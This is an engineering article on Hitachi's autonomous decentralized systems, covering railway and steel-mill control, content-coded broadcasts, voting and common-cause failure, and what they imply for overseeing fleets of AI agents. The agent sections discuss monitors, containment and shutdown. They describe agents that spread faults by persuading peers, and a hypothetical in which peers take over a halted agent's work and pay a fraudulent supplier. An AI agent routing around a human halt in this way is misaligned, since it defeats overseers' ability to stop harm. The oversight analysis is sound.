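# Autonomous decentralized systems engineering and the oversight of AI agent fleets

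## Where autonomous decentralized systems came from and what overseeing a fleet of AI agents means

An autonomous decentralized system (ADS) is a control system made up of self-managing subsystems that keep working and coordinating while others fail, are repaired or join. No central computer directs them. Engineers at the Japanese company Hitachi proposed the idea in 1977, and railways, steel mills and ticket gates in Japan now run on it.

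Companies that use artificial intelligence now have a similar problem. They run AI agents, language models that carry out tasks over many steps, in numbers too large for people to watch individually. They need to find the faulty agents and limit the damage while the others keep working. The railway engineers have decades of practice with systems that nearly always contain a broken part. But they also assumed that no part may command another, which fits poorly with the aim of keeping AI agents under human control.

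### Central computers and their limits

Hitachi started developing control computers for industry in 1960 and at first tried to make them reliable by preventing faults, using selected components, fewer connections and accelerated ageing tests. Ihara and Funabashi, two of its engineers, recall in *Systems Approach to Computing Dependability in and out of Hitachi* that the company counted the absence of faults as an engineering achievement and did not accept designs that merely tolerated them. Customers gradually accepted redundancy. In 1972 COMTRAC, the traffic control system of the Shinkansen high-speed railway, ran the same programs in step on two computers, and a purpose-built comparator checked their route commands against each other. When the two disagreed, the comparator cut off both outputs, started a check program on each machine, compared the results with a stored pattern and passed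 on the commands of the machine whose result matched. A later version added a third computer on standby, which could be switched in after about 2.5 seconds, within the three-second delay that train control could tolerate.

That later version reportedly reached more than 99.999% availability with no unsafe outputs, so a central computer could be very dependable. But it was far harder to enlarge or replace one while trains were running. As systems grew, engineers also found it harder to isolate a faulty part, and Ihara and Funabashi write that a fault sometimes caused a "domino effect" through the rest of the system.

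*Autonomous Distributed System for Railway Traffic Control* (Ihara, Matsumaru and colleagues, 1981) illustrates the difficulty by comparing railway control systems. Under fully central control, extending a line meant laying new cable between the control centre and the added stations, and if the central computer failed, staff had to set every route by hand. Many operators had moved to a partly decentralized arrangement, with a microcomputer at each station but no links between stations. With this arrangement, a single change required work at every station, and only simple functions kept working if the centre failed.

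### The change of view in 1977

Accounts of the idea's origin differ slightly in emphasis. Hirokazu Ihara, in a lecture at Shinshu University, *Society 5.0の技術者像* (2019), traced it to a conversation with a Professor Ishii that connected molecular biology with the new microcomputers. Kinji Mori, who dates his own proposal to 1977, named the 4-bit microcomputer and optical fibre as the prompt in *New Trend in Applications of Autonomous Decentralized System to Industry* (2005). This hardware mattered because it removed the cost penalty that had made distributed designs unattractive. Mori's deeper reason was that constant change in the system and its surroundings had become normal, so engineers could no longer specify the whole system and then build it.

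Ihara and colleagues took the living organism as their model. An organism always contains parts that do not work, and metabolism and growth constantly change its condition, yet it still achieves its purpose almost completely. Engineers had described their systems as running, broken, under test or under extension, and regarded only "running" as the proper condition. The 1981 paper instead treats the so-called abnormal condition as the usual one, and a system with every part in order as being in just one of its many possible states. Mori and Shiibashi (2009), in *Trend of Autonomous Decentralized System Technologies and Their Application in IC Card*, shorten the principle to "being faulty is normal".

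An ADS is built up from its subsystems, whereas conventional design starts with the whole system and divides it into parts. Each subsystem has its own clearly defined purpose and functions, and joining them produces the system, so nobody has to know its final shape. The idea was modeled on biological cells, which share one structure and one set of genetic information but behave differently depending on where they are. The organ they form works although no cell appears to be in charge.

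The biological analogy is loose, as its inventors acknowledged. Ihara and colleagues concede that their railway designs make considerable compromises with the technology of the day. Ihara and Funabashi later observed that the brain and sense organs form a hierarchy. They extended the concept to layers from the cell to the United Nations, but maintained that no layer has authority over another.

If faults are normal, the share of time in which everything works is a poor measure of quality. Ihara and colleagues proposed "functional reliability" instead, the share of its functions that a system can be expected to perform:

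R = Σ f(Sᵢ) · P(Sᵢ)

Here Sᵢ is one possible set of surviving subsystems, f(Sᵢ) is the fraction of all functions that set can still perform, and P(Sᵢ) is the probability of finding the system in that state. If a line has ten stations, each carrying a tenth of the functions and each working 99% of the time independently of the others, all ten work at once only about 90% of the time (0.99 to the tenth power), but R is 0.99. R is higher for a design in which a failure disables one station than for one in which the same failure stops the line.

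### Two properties and three conditions

The 1981 railway design puts a control unit in each station. The unit holds that station's timetable, tracks the trains, sets their routes and runs the passenger displays. A double loop of optical fibre connects the stations to the control room, where a management computer distributes timetables and collects records.

Mori and Shiibashi call a system an ADS if it has two properties. The first, autonomous controllability, means that when one subsystem fails, is under repair or joins, the others can still manage themselves and perform their own functions. On the railway, if one station's control unit stops working, the staff there take over by hand, and the other stations go on tracking and routing trains. *Autonomous Controllability of Decentralized Control System for Attaining Fault-Tolerance* (Mori, Sano and colleagues, 1984), the early formal treatment,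 sets the slightly stronger condition that each controller must be able to control its own region even before the others exist. Ordinary controllability in control theory does not account for controllers that have failed or have not yet been built.

Autonomous coordinability means that under the same disturbances the remaining subsystems can also coordinate their individual aims. For example, if the management computer in the control room fails, the station units exchange data among themselves and keep running trains to the timetable. The stations can still adjust how long a train waits at the platform, but the more advanced work of restoring a disrupted timetable stops until the computer is working again.

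A system has these properties only if its subsystems meet three conditions. One is uniformity of structure, which means that every subsystem is self-contained and joins the system in the same way. The transmission units on the railway's fibre loop have identical hardware and software, and no special unit runs the loop, so a fault in one unit stays local and technicians can diagnose the whole loop from any point.

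Locality of information requires each subsystem to manage itself and coordinate with others using only the information around it. This matters because a failure elsewhere may cut communication, and a subsystem that needed information about the whole system could then no longer work. On a railway, for example, a station unit works from its own timetable and the trains in its area. When a failed controller comes back, it can read its starting state from the process it controls, such as the trains and equipment on a railway, without requesting it from a centre.

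The third condition is equality of function, which means that no subsystem may direct another. Units on the railway loop broadcast messages labelled by content, and each receiver picks out what it needs, so a sender cannot make a particular station act. The chapter by Mori and Lu in Mori and Kunifuji (2018), *Autonomous Decentralized Systems and their Applications in Transport and Infrastructure*, contrasts this with a hierarchy, where the lower computers cannot continue once instructions from above stop.

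Equality was never quite complete in practice. The stations of 1981 took no moment-to-moment orders, but they got their timetable from the management computer, and this common plan let them run for a while without central control.

The idea has had its own academic conference since 1993, the International Symposium on Autonomous Decentralized Systems (ISADS), normally held every two years. Mori and Shiibashi also place IBM's autonomic computing project in this line of research. The project began in 2001 and aimed to create computers that manage themselves.

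### Agents, fleets and oversight

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and reading the results. The International AI Safety Report 2026 similarly defines agents as systems that plan, reason and use tools to accomplish real-world tasks, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released joint guidance with five partner agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to Reed Smith's *Interagency AI agent guidance*, it concentrates on systems in which several agents work together, each with its own LLM, tools, permissions, memory, external data, inputs and outputs. In autonomous decentralized systems (ADS) terms, each of these agents is a fairly self-contained subsystem.

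A fleet is a large number of such agents that one organisation runs at the same time, or that share infrastructure. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents. Six hundred are coding agents, which fix bugs, write tests and merge changes into shared code. The other 400 are office agents, which answer mail, match invoices to orders and book travel. The agents pass work to each other, so an office agent can turn a customer's complaint into a repair job for a coding agent. All 1,000 use the same LLM and differ only in their instructions, tools and permissions, much as cells with the same DNA do different jobs in different places.

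If each of the company's 1,000 agents takes 200 actions a day, the company is responsible for 200,000 actions a day. A person who checks one action a minute for eight hours can check 480, so checking everything by hand would take more than 400 people. Software or other AI models therefore have to do most of the checking, while people review a small selection.

Oversight of a fleet means that people can find out what the agents are doing and can overrule them. It has four parts, which need different mechanisms. In monitoring, a program, a model or a person follows what agents do and raises an alarm or blocks an action, for instance when a coding agent issues a command that would delete a customer database. Containment limits in advance what an agent can reach or change. If the coding agent has no access to the live database, its command fails whether or not anybody is watching.

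Correction means fixing problems while the work continues. The company reverses a bad change, rewrites an agent's instructions or replaces the model it runs on. Shutdown means stopping one agent, a group or all 1,000. This takes care, because an agent stopped halfway through a payment run leaves some suppliers unpaid.

The companion report on agentic risk in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) is organised around ten principles rather than these four parts. Least privilege, giving an agent only the access its task requires, belongs to containment. Auditability and traceable identity support monitoring, and shutdown depends on interruptibility. Multi-agent stability has no obvious place among the four parts because it concerns how agents behave together, and a company could monitor and contain each agent separately without achieving it.

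### No master, but someone who can overrule

Under Mori and Shiibashi's equality condition, every subsystem must manage itself "without directing to or being directed from the other subsystems". A monitor that can halt a coding agent directs that agent, so the condition, read strictly, rules out oversight from inside the system. An engineer who wants both equality and oversight has to decide where to place the overseer and what happens when it fails.

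The railway designers did let dispatchers intervene manually through the control room's own unit when the management computer was down. But Ihara and colleagues also describe a failure of the control room's link to the loop. The room then receives no automatic data, the trains keep running, and dispatchers work out the situation by radio and telephone. Letting the trains continue is right for a railway, because a train full of passengers has to reach the next station under almost any circumstances.

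If the 1,000 agents were in the same position and their monitoring server crashed, they would go on sending mail and merging code with nobody watching. The company could instead make every agent stop when the monitor stops responding, but the monitor would then be the kind of central computer Hitachi wanted to eliminate, one whose failure halts everything. A mixed rule could stop agents that can move money and let agents that only draft text continue, but somebody would first have to sort the agents by the harm they could do.

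Railways could favour continuity because other safeguards backed up traffic control. In the older COMTRAC, as Ihara and Funabashi explain, the traditional signalling system still prevented collisions. The 1981 design likewise prescribes redundant equipment and fail-safe logic for any subsystem on which lives depend. A controller could keep trains moving on partial information because a separate mechanism would stop them if they came too close. Agent fleets have no ready-made counterpart to that mechanism. Hardly anyone can say what makes an office agent's correspondence unsafe as exactly as a signal engineer can say what makes two trains on one stretch of track unsafe.

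AI agents also fail differently from station units, which fall silent or send bad data when they break. Agents that share an LLM may all make the same mistake at once, and a faulty agent can persuade the others to follow it by sending them a plausible message. It may also pursue the wrong goal competently, so that its output looks like good work.

Fault tolerance can undermine human oversight. Suppose a company halts an invoice agent because it has been paying a fraudulent supplier. If the fleet follows the ADS pattern, the other agents detect a missing subsystem and take over its work. One of them picks up the unpaid invoices, finds the same supplier in the queue and pays it.

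## How an autonomous decentralized system works

Subsystems use broadcasts instead of commands. These broadcasts travel through a shared medium called the data field, which physically consists of an ordinary network and the memory of the computers on it. The way messages travel through the data field explains most of what is unusual about an ADS, including how engineers can enlarge, test and repair one while it runs.

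### One message through the data field

Mori and Shiibashi call a subsystem an "atom". It contains application modules, which are the programs that do the work, and an autonomous control processor (ACP), which manages the subsystem and handles its messages. Despite its name, an ACP can be software rather than a separate chip. Sameshima, Kawano and colleagues (2002) describe it as middleware, a layer between the network and the application programs, in *A Timing and Location Transparent Data-field Architecture and On-line Expansion*.

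Steel production was an early application. One module draws up the production schedule, and several control subsystems run the machinery, each in its own region of the plant. When a new schedule is ready, the ACP of the scheduling subsystem attaches a content code, a label for what the message is about, and broadcasts the message to the whole data field. If the code for schedules is 12, the message consists of the number 12 and the schedule, with no receiver's address.

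Every ACP on the network compares the code with the codes that its own modules have registered. The control subsystems have registered code 12, so their ACPs keep a copy of the message. A computer that only monitors the cooling water has not registered that code, so its ACP ignores the message.

Besides the schedule, a control module may need the temperature of the steel (code 31) and a progress report from the region next door (code 47) before it can start. The ACP collects these inputs, sorts them by time stamp or serial number if necessary, and starts the module once the last one has arrived. The module broadcasts its result under another code, and that result may be the last input that a module elsewhere in the plant needs. This is called data-driven execution, and it removes the need for a central controller that fixes in advance which program runs when.

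Ihara and Funabashi explain that they gave up addresses to make senders independent of the system's layout. In a conventional exchange, the sender and receiver first make contact, so the sender needs information about the layout of the whole system and which subsystem must have the data. Changing the layout can then mean changing the senders too. With content codes, the mill can add a twentieth control subsystem without changing the scheduling software. Broadcasting the schedule to 20 subsystems also takes one message instead of 20.

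But every ACP has to look at every message, which becomes a burden as traffic grows. Mori and Shiibashi address this by dividing a large system into several smaller data fields. ISO (2003), the international standard for an industrial network of this kind called ADS-net, also allows multicast groups, so that a message goes to only some of the computers in a field.

Ihara and Funabashi also prohibit any common file, because subsystems that depend on one shared resource are no longer isolated from each other. Each subsystem keeps its own copy of the data it has received, so if the computer that produced the data breaks down, the others can continue with what they have in memory.

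The system still needs some central agreement, because a content code must mean the same thing throughout a data field and somebody has to maintain the list of codes. The ISO standard provides for each device to declare which codes its programs produce and which they consume. In effect, engineers have moved the information about which programs need which data out of the senders' programs and into these declarations, where they can change it more easily. Equipment from different makers can share a data field only if the makers follow the same rules, and Hitachi says the ADS-net protocol has been open to the public since 1999.

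A code alone also provides little information about the data it identifies. A program written ten years after the sensor it reads could easily mistake a Fahrenheit temperature for Celsius. In *Next-generation Autonomous Decentralized Architecture and DX-ready Industrial Edge Computers*, Ogawa, Nomizu and colleagues propose attaching context to each code, such as the unit and format, so that a program added later can obtain this information while the system is running. Their "virtual data field" also connects programs regardless of which machine they run on, because with cloud computing, engineers can no longer assume that a program stays in one place.

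A more serious weakness is that a sender with no list of receivers cannot check that all of them got the message. Sameshima and colleagues call this a trade-off between guaranteed delivery and flexibility. ADS-net compensates in part by having each computer broadcast a "keep alive" message at regular intervals, which also reports any fault in that computer. If the messages stop for longer than a set time, the other computers can detect a problem with the sender. But a computer that is still broadcasting may have missed the schedule.

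### Adding parts while the system runs

Railways have good reason to want systems they can expand without a shutdown. Kunifuji, Miura and colleagues (2011) note in *A proposal of safety-related autonomous decentralised technology and its practical application* that engineers can work on signalling only during a very short period around midnight. If every extension requires changes throughout the system, the work has to be spread over many nights.

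Mori and Shiibashi distinguish three levels of online expansion. At module level, engineers install a new program and its database in an existing subsystem, or move them there from another one. The program registers the codes it needs with the local ACP, and no other subsystem has to be notified. If a mill moves its quality-control program to a faster computer, for example, the temperature sensors keep broadcasting code 31 and the program receives it at its new location.

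At the subsystem level, engineers can build, modify, add or remove a whole subsystem while the others operate. The others don't need to be notified of a new subsystem, which starts receiving data as soon as its ACP listens for the right codes. Senders also need no changes when a subsystem is removed. Only the modules that used its output are affected, and they need either another source or a rule for operating without one.

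System-level expansion joins two complete ADSs. Engineers can merge the two data fields into one, so that every message reaches both systems. Or they can keep the fields separate and connect them through a gateway, a subsystem that belongs to both and passes messages between them. A content code is unique only within its own data field, so before merging two fields, engineers must find and renumber any codes that the systems use for different things. A gateway avoids this and can also block unwanted traffic, but if it fails, the two systems lose contact.

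A new subsystem does not receive the data that the others received before it joined, which Sameshima and colleagues identified as a limit of the original data field. They divide the data in a control system into three types. Momentary data, such as the state of a machine, are soon sent again. Steady data, such as a production plan, stay valid until updated, so a computer that was off during the update will work from an old plan. Historical data, such as a record of what the plant has produced, accumulate, so a gap stays in the record. The senders cannot store everything in case it is needed, because nobody can predict how long a repair will take or what data an unforeseen program will require.

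Their solution adds storage to the data field. Every message gets a serial number as well as its content code, and one or more computers keep the messages for a set time. For historical data they keep every message, and for steady data only the latest. The storing computer regularly broadcasts the newest serial number it holds for each code. Suppose a controller returns from repair with production plans up to number 40, and the storing computer broadcasts 43 as the newest number. The controller broadcasts a request for 41 to 43, the storing computer resends them, and the controller's middleware delivers them to the application in order before any newer messages. Other computers also receive the repeated messages but discard them because the numbers are older than those they already have.

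Recovery therefore works without addresses too. Sameshima and colleagues applied the method in a factory where each production line had its own controller. Staff had to stop lines for adjustment several times a day. Previously, they had restored settings and production data by hand after each stop, and sometimes they had to stop other lines too. With stored messages, they could stop and restart one line while the others kept running. Each controller also held enough of the production plan to keep working for a while without instructions, as the railway's station units did with their timetables.

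### Testing with live data

Replacing software in a running system is risky because the new version may fail on data that its developers did not think of. An ADS lets engineers test the new version on real data first. Each module has an online mode and a test mode, and test messages travel through the same data field as live ones. Ihara and Funabashi point out that this removes the need for separate test hardware, because a content code can also stand for test data or a maintenance procedure.

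Mori and Shiibashi describe two kinds of test, in which engineers feed either test data to a module in online mode or live data to a module in test mode. Suppose engineers at a steel mill want to replace the program that sets the gap between two rollers. The new version runs in test mode and receives the same schedule and temperatures as the old one. It calculates a gap and broadcasts the result with a test flag, so that other subsystems do not execute it as a command.

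Two testers supervise the process. The built-in tester, which is part of each subsystem's ACP, switches the module into test mode, generates test data, checks the results and keeps the module's output from reaching any machinery. The external tester is an ordinary application module elsewhere in the data field. It follows the test data and the flagged results, compares them and broadcasts a message if it finds a fault. Only the built-in tester decides, based on the results, whether the module goes into online mode, so the decision stays within the subsystem.

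This test is much more realistic than one in a laboratory, but it still has two limitations. The live data contain only the situations that arise during the test, which may not include a rare fault in the plant. Also, because the new program's output is blocked, the old program still controls the rollers. If the new program would gradually push the gap between the rollers too far in one direction, each of its results could look reasonable, and the error would appear only once it controlled the machine.

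Online testing remains one of the design's main attractions. Hitachi's *System concept (ADS-net)* lists it among the reasons for choosing the network. Ogawa and colleagues argue that it keeps down the cost of quality assurance, because engineers do not have to stop a large system to test an addition.

### Copies and votes

Important modules run in several copies, on the same or different subsystems. Mori and Shiibashi let the number of copies depend on the module's importance, so a plant need not duplicate whole computers to protect one program. The copies run independently, without synchronizing, and all broadcast their results under the same content code.

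Each message also carries an event number to identify results that belong together. Suppose three copies of the roller program respond to event 508, and two give a gap of 4 mm while the third wrongly gives 7 mm. All three values go out into the data field. The receiving ACP matches them by code and event number, takes a majority vote and passes 4 mm to its application module.

A faulty copy broadcasts its result like the others because the fault has not yet been detected, and the copy usually cannot judge its own output. Broadcasting every result lets each receiver compare them. The faulty subsystem's ACP can also read the other copies' results from the data field, detect that its own module disagrees with them and start to recover. In the meantime, the subsystem can keep working by using the correct value from the others.

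Conventional redundant systems also compare results, but generally in one place, as COMTRAC did with its comparator. A fault in such a device affects everything that depends on it. In an ADS, every receiver has its own voter, so a broken voter affects only the subsystem that contains it.

The vote can close after a fixed time or once a certain number of results have arrived. Either rule is a necessary compromise, because waiting for all three results would allow one dead copy to hold up the machine, while closing after two may leave the receiver with 4 mm and 7 mm and no majority. The design documents do not settle the mathematical question of how many copies a vote needs to protect against different kinds of fault.

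### Safety on the railway

A wrong signal can kill people, not just spoil some steel as a wrong roller gap does, so signalling engineers require equipment to be fail-safe. *SAINT Integrated Signaling System with High Reliability and Safety* (Sasaki, Hondo and Ebuchi, 2008) explains this as erring on the side of safety whatever happens. The original two properties of an ADS do not guarantee this, because subsystems could continue to manage themselves and coordinate while sending two trains towards each other.

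*Safety Technologies in Autonomous Decentralized Railway Control System and its Future Studies* (Ryoki, Kunifuji and Itoh, 2018) adds a third property, autonomous safety. If any subsystem fails, is under repair or joins the system, the others can still maintain safety. Each subsystem must be able, without outside help, to detect faults, respond to them safely and convert data between networks with different safety requirements.

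Their design extends the ADS approach to the signals. Railway control has three layers, which manage the traffic, set the routes and operate the signals. Large Japanese railways already used ADSs for the upper two. In the signal layer, a computer in the station's machine room still controlled each lamp and set of points by applying a voltage to separate copper wires, so adding a signal required a lot of manual wiring and risked mistakes. In the new system, a logic controller in the signal house broadcasts commands over optical fibre. Field controllers beside the track pick out the commands for their own signals, carry them out and broadcast reports back.

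Signals cannot wait indefinitely for data, so Ryoki and colleagues modify data-driven execution. Each ACP runs on a fixed cycle. If an input has not arrived when the application is due to start, the application starts with a preset default value instead.

They also consider how often to send data. A subsystem can broadcast a value only when it changes, which keeps traffic low, but then silence could mean either that nothing has changed or that a message was lost. The sender must ask for confirmation and repeat lost messages, which takes too long for the most urgent data. If the subsystem instead broadcasts the value in every cycle, changed or not, a missing message is a clear sign of trouble, but traffic is much higher. Ryoki and colleagues roughly estimate that their signal network needs over 3 megabits per second, while the existing train radio of the railway company JR East carries less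 than 0.5. They would therefore have to reduce the traffic before they could replace the fibre with radio.

#### Who tests the tester?

As in the steel mill, every subsystem has a built-in tester, which checks the hardware and the applications. The tester shuts down the whole subsystem if it finds a hardware fault, but stops only the affected application if the fault is in software. When other subsystems detect that expected data are missing, they use default values.

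This works as long as the built-in tester is sound. A broken tester may do no visible harm for months and then fail to report the first real fault. The external tester, a separate subsystem, looks for such hidden defects. When it finds one, it broadcasts a warning to all subsystems in the data field. They then replace the suspect subsystem's data with defaults, even if that subsystem is still sending messages that look normal. If the ACP or the built-in tester is at fault, the external tester also shuts the subsystem down.

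That last power, which lets one subsystem switch off another, departs from the principle of equality. In Mori and Shiibashi's online test, the external tester only announced a fault and left the decision to the subsystem concerned. Ryoki and colleagues could not rely on that subsystem to decide, because the part that would have to make the decision may be the part that has failed.

The ACPs also check every message. They use redundancy codes, extra digits calculated from the content, to detect data that changed on the way, and serial numbers and time-outs to detect late or missing messages. Ryoki and colleagues say that delivery to the wrong destination cannot occur "in principle", because messages have no destination. An engineer could still cause much the same error by registering the wrong content code, so that a program receives an intact message about something else.

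#### Four kinds of default value

A default value should keep as much of the service going as is safe. What is safe depends on the use, so Ryoki and colleagues want the receiving application to specify its own default. Two programs that miss the same message may then respond quite differently. They list four types:

| Default value | What the application gets | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Previous value | The value from the last cycle | A platform display continues to show the last known delay |
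| Application-specified value | A constant that its designers chose | A signalling program treats a section of track as occupied |
| No data | An empty input that it must not use | A program that averages several readings leaves one out |
| Flag | A marker that the data missed the deadline | A maintenance program records a fault |

Reusing the previous value is best for keeping a service available, but that value becomes less trustworthy with every cycle. If an outdated value could cause an accident, the designers have to find a constant that is safe in all circumstances.

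#### Gateways and filters

Each of the three layers has its own data field, and gateways connect them. The layers differ in how quickly they need data and how much protection the data require. A message may need only minimal redundancy code for ordinary reliable operation, but safety-critical use requires several different codes and a greater Hamming distance (the number of bits that must change to turn one valid message into another). The ACP converts messages between these standards, using the content code to determine which one applies. The conversion protects the data from then on, but it cannot correct a value that was already wrong when it arrived.

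Gateways also protect control systems from information systems. In ATOS, the traffic control system for the Tokyo area, the computers that set routes need timetables and delay data from the information side, which has heavier and less predictable traffic. Mori and Shiibashi describe two filters. One estimates the response time from the current workload on both sides and holds a message back if the response would come too late. The other blocks messages that the control side has no use for. The control system determines when and how it uses data from the information system, while the information system can use control data at any time to follow the trains and revise the timetable.

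An alarm has to reach every subsystem, so Ryoki and colleagues provide a separate data field for emergencies, connected to all the others.

### When a signal controller falls silent

*An IP network-based signal control system for automatic block signal* (Hayakawa, Miura and colleagues, 2010) describes a similar signalling system for the line between stations, in which a fault can be followed from start to finish. The track is divided into sections, and only one train may be in a section at a time. At each section, a field controller operates the signal at the entrance and detects trains using an electric circuit through the rails. It reports to the logic controller, which determines what every signal should show.

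Suppose trains run from section 7 through section 6 to section 5, and the detection unit in the field controller for section 6 breaks down. The field controller last reported that the section was clear, and the logic controller's cycle now ends without a new report.

If the logic controller used the previous value, it would keep treating section 6 as clear even though a train might have entered since. Hayakawa and colleagues instead have it treat the section as occupied and set the signal to stop. Ryoki and colleagues call a value like "occupied" an application-specified default. It may well be wrong, but if so, the only consequence is that a train waits. A passenger display that missed the same report could safely keep using its previous value.

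The neighbouring sections keep working, but trains soon queue up behind the red signal. Under the older procedure, drivers pass through the faulty section with special caution, which greatly reduces the number of trains the line can carry. With the new system, normal running can resume before the repair. A dispatcher checks that the rails are in order and uses a remote terminal to mark the detection circuit of section 6 as faulty. The first train then goes through under the dispatcher's control. After that, the logic controller treats the section as clear and lets the signal show proceed.

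From the second train on, the logic controller works out the state of section 6 from the sections on either side. When section 7 changes from occupied to clear, the train must have moved into section 6, so the controller marks section 6 as occupied. When section 5 later changes from occupied to clear, the train has left that section too, so the controller marks section 6 as clear.

Both changes come later than they would with a working detector. A train's front enters section 6 before its rear leaves section 7, so section 6 briefly counts as clear with a train in it. This is safe because section 7 still counts as occupied, which keeps the next train out. Section 6 then counts as occupied until the train has also left section 5. This delay is also safe, but it reduces the line's capacity because the next train may have to wait longer, as if sections 5 and 6 were one.

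This recovery also needs people, because a default value cannot show whether the rails are intact or whether a train is standing on the faulty section. Hayakawa and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet decided how staff would confirm these things before using the function in practice.

The system in this example still depends heavily on the logic controller, which collects all the reports and issues all the commands, so the signal network has the shape of a star. Ryoki and colleagues call the result a complete ADS in every layer, which overstates how decentralized it is. Kunifuji, Kogure and colleagues, in the earlier *A Novel Railway Signal Control System Based on the Internet* (2008), call the logic controller a centralized device and discuss autonomous distributed signal control as a next step. The controller has a duplicate in case of failure. As future work, Ryoki and colleagues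 propose letting field controllers work out their next commands from one another's reports, which would make the network a mesh.

### Assumptions about faults

The design documents give good reason to believe that the mechanism is coherent. A reader can take a fault, such as the broken detector, and trace which component detects it, what that component does and how the others respond. No subsystem needs information that the fault would have made unavailable. However, the documents cannot establish that real faults will be of the kinds the designers expected.

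Voting works if the copies fail separately. But three copies of the same program contain the same bugs, so in the same situation all three may produce the same wrong answer, which then wins the vote. The ACP can have this problem as well as the application modules. Ihara and Funabashi interpret uniformity to mean that every subsystem has the same ACP, so a bug in it could affect the message filter, the voter and the built-in tester everywhere at once. Uniformity makes the system easy to extend and diagnose, but it also makes possible a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables many parts together.

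The error checks have a similar limit, because they catch only messages that are damaged, late or missing. If the detector for section 6 had kept reporting "clear" with a train in the section, instead of falling silent, its message would have arrived on time, with the right serial number and a correct redundancy code. Only a test of the detector itself, or a comparison with its neighbours, could have exposed the fault. The external tester provides some protection, but it is also a subsystem and can have hidden defects.

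Finally, using default values assumes that a safe substitute exists. Railways have a simple one, because a stationary train is usually safe. A chemical plant may not, because closing a valve can be as dangerous as leaving it open. IEC (2019), the international specification of the ADS-net protocol, defines how applications issue and deliver messages but expressly does not specify what applications do with them. The application's developer therefore has to know which value is safe, and a wrong choice will not show in the network until a message goes missing.

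## What theory says about redundancy and local information

Engineers can calculate in advance how much protection redundancy gives if they know how the parts fail. Redundancy protects an ADS well when subsystems fail independently and stop sending messages when they fail. It gives much less protection when one cause affects several subsystems or a faulty part sends false messages.

### Counting the functions that survive

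The conventional definition of reliability treats a system as either running without failure or not. Shiibashi, Kuroda and colleagues (2007) object in *Research of Reliability Technology in Heterogeneous Autonomous Decentralized Assurance Systems* that this yes-or-no measure does not suit systems that gradually gain and lose functions. Functional reliability R, the expected share of working functions, avoids this problem. Other Japanese engineers used similar measures. For instance, Serizawa and Ohba (1992) calculated "functional availability" for centralized, hierarchical and autonomous decentralized control of a power network.

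Decentralizing a system does not by itself raise R. The line of ten stations, each working 99% of the time, has an R of 0.99, but so does a single central computer that carries all the functions and works just as often. If the ten stations also depend on a network that works 99.9% of the time, their R falls to about 0.989, slightly below that of the central computer.

The gain has to come from surviving subsystems taking over the failed one's functions. If a neighbouring station can take over half of a failed station's functions, R rises to about 0.995. *Flexible Reconstitution Distributed Control System* (Kamimura, Ito and Kato, 1983) proposed a design without spares, in which working controllers take over from any failed one, and calculated that more functions would survive than with the usual triple controllers. *Evaluation Technique for System Decomposition Based on Functional Reliability*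 (Orimo and Mori, 1992) used the measure to weigh the losses from splitting a system against the gains, and showed that the gains can make up for the losses in a loop network.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a function. For Suica, JR East's fare card system, Mori and Shiibashi counted the amount of data that the cards and servers have in common as the function, because the gates need consistent data to reject invalid cards and calculate fares. Shiibashi and colleagues found in simulations that a decentralized model scored higher than a centralized one. This is useful evidence, but the system's developers chose both the measure and the models.

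R also hides common-mode failures, because it is an average. Suppose the ten stations share a power supply that fails 1% of the time and nothing else ever breaks. R is 0.99, the same as with ten independent stations, but now every failure stops the whole line. R cannot fall below zero either, so it can represent a station that falls silent and contributes nothing, but not a subsystem that does damage, such as an AI agent that pays fraudulent invoices.

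### Voting and shared causes

Suppose three replicas of a program each give a wrong result 5% of the time, and the receiver takes a majority vote, as in the steel mill. The vote fails if at least two replicas are wrong. If they fail independently, there are three possible pairs, so the probability that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or about 0.71%. The probability that all three are wrong is 0.05³, or about 0.01%. The vote therefore fails about 0.7% of the time, roughly a seventh as often as a single replica.

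Voting helps only if the replicas are right more often than wrong. If three replicas err independently and each is wrong 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time.

The beta-factor model adds a shared cause of failure by splitting each component's failures into an independent part and a part common to all components, where β is the common fraction. If β is 0.2, a fifth of the 5% is common, so all replicas fail together 1% of the time. In the remaining 99% of cases, each replica has a 4% chance of failing by itself, and the probability that at least two do is 3 × 0.04² × 0.96 + 0.04³, or 0.0047. The vote's total failure probability is therefore 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0047, or about 1.5%.

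| Replicas | Vote fails, all failures independent | Vote fails, a fifth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1.06% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 1.01% |

Adding replicas cannot reduce the failure rate below the 1% that comes from the shared cause. With three replicas, halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the failure rate to about 1.1%, which is nearly as large a reduction as adding two replicas would give. To get below 0.1%, the engineers would have to reduce β to less than 0.02, regardless of the number of replicas.

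Real values of β can be higher than engineers assume. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It recommended values between 11% and 20% for valves, detectors and other safety equipment, where an industry handbook had used 5% to 7%. Common cause failures varied greatly between installations, and some installations had none for certain types of equipment. An average β may therefore be a poor estimate for a particular plant.

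Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* distinguishes the root cause of a shared failure, which explains why an item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why the same cause affected several items. Analysts find coupling factors by looking for similarities between the items, such as the same design, software, maintenance staff, procedures or location. The subsystems of an ADS are deliberately uniform, so they have many of these similarities. AI agents that all run on one LLM have an even stronger coupling factor.

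The 1% floor depends on the assumption that a shared cause disables every replica. Rausand distinguishes such complete failures from partial ones, in which several but not all items fail. If a cause disables two of seven replicas, the other five still win the vote, so the beta-factor model can be too pessimistic about large groups. Failures with a shared cause can also happen at different times. Rausand's example is gas detectors in a humid room, which may fail a long time apart. Regular tests could then find the first broken detector, and engineers could dry the room before the others fail.

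### Independently written programs

Copies of one program share its bugs, so β is close to 1 for failures caused by bugs. N-version programming is an attempt to reduce β by having several teams write their own programs from the same specification, in the hope that they will make different mistakes.

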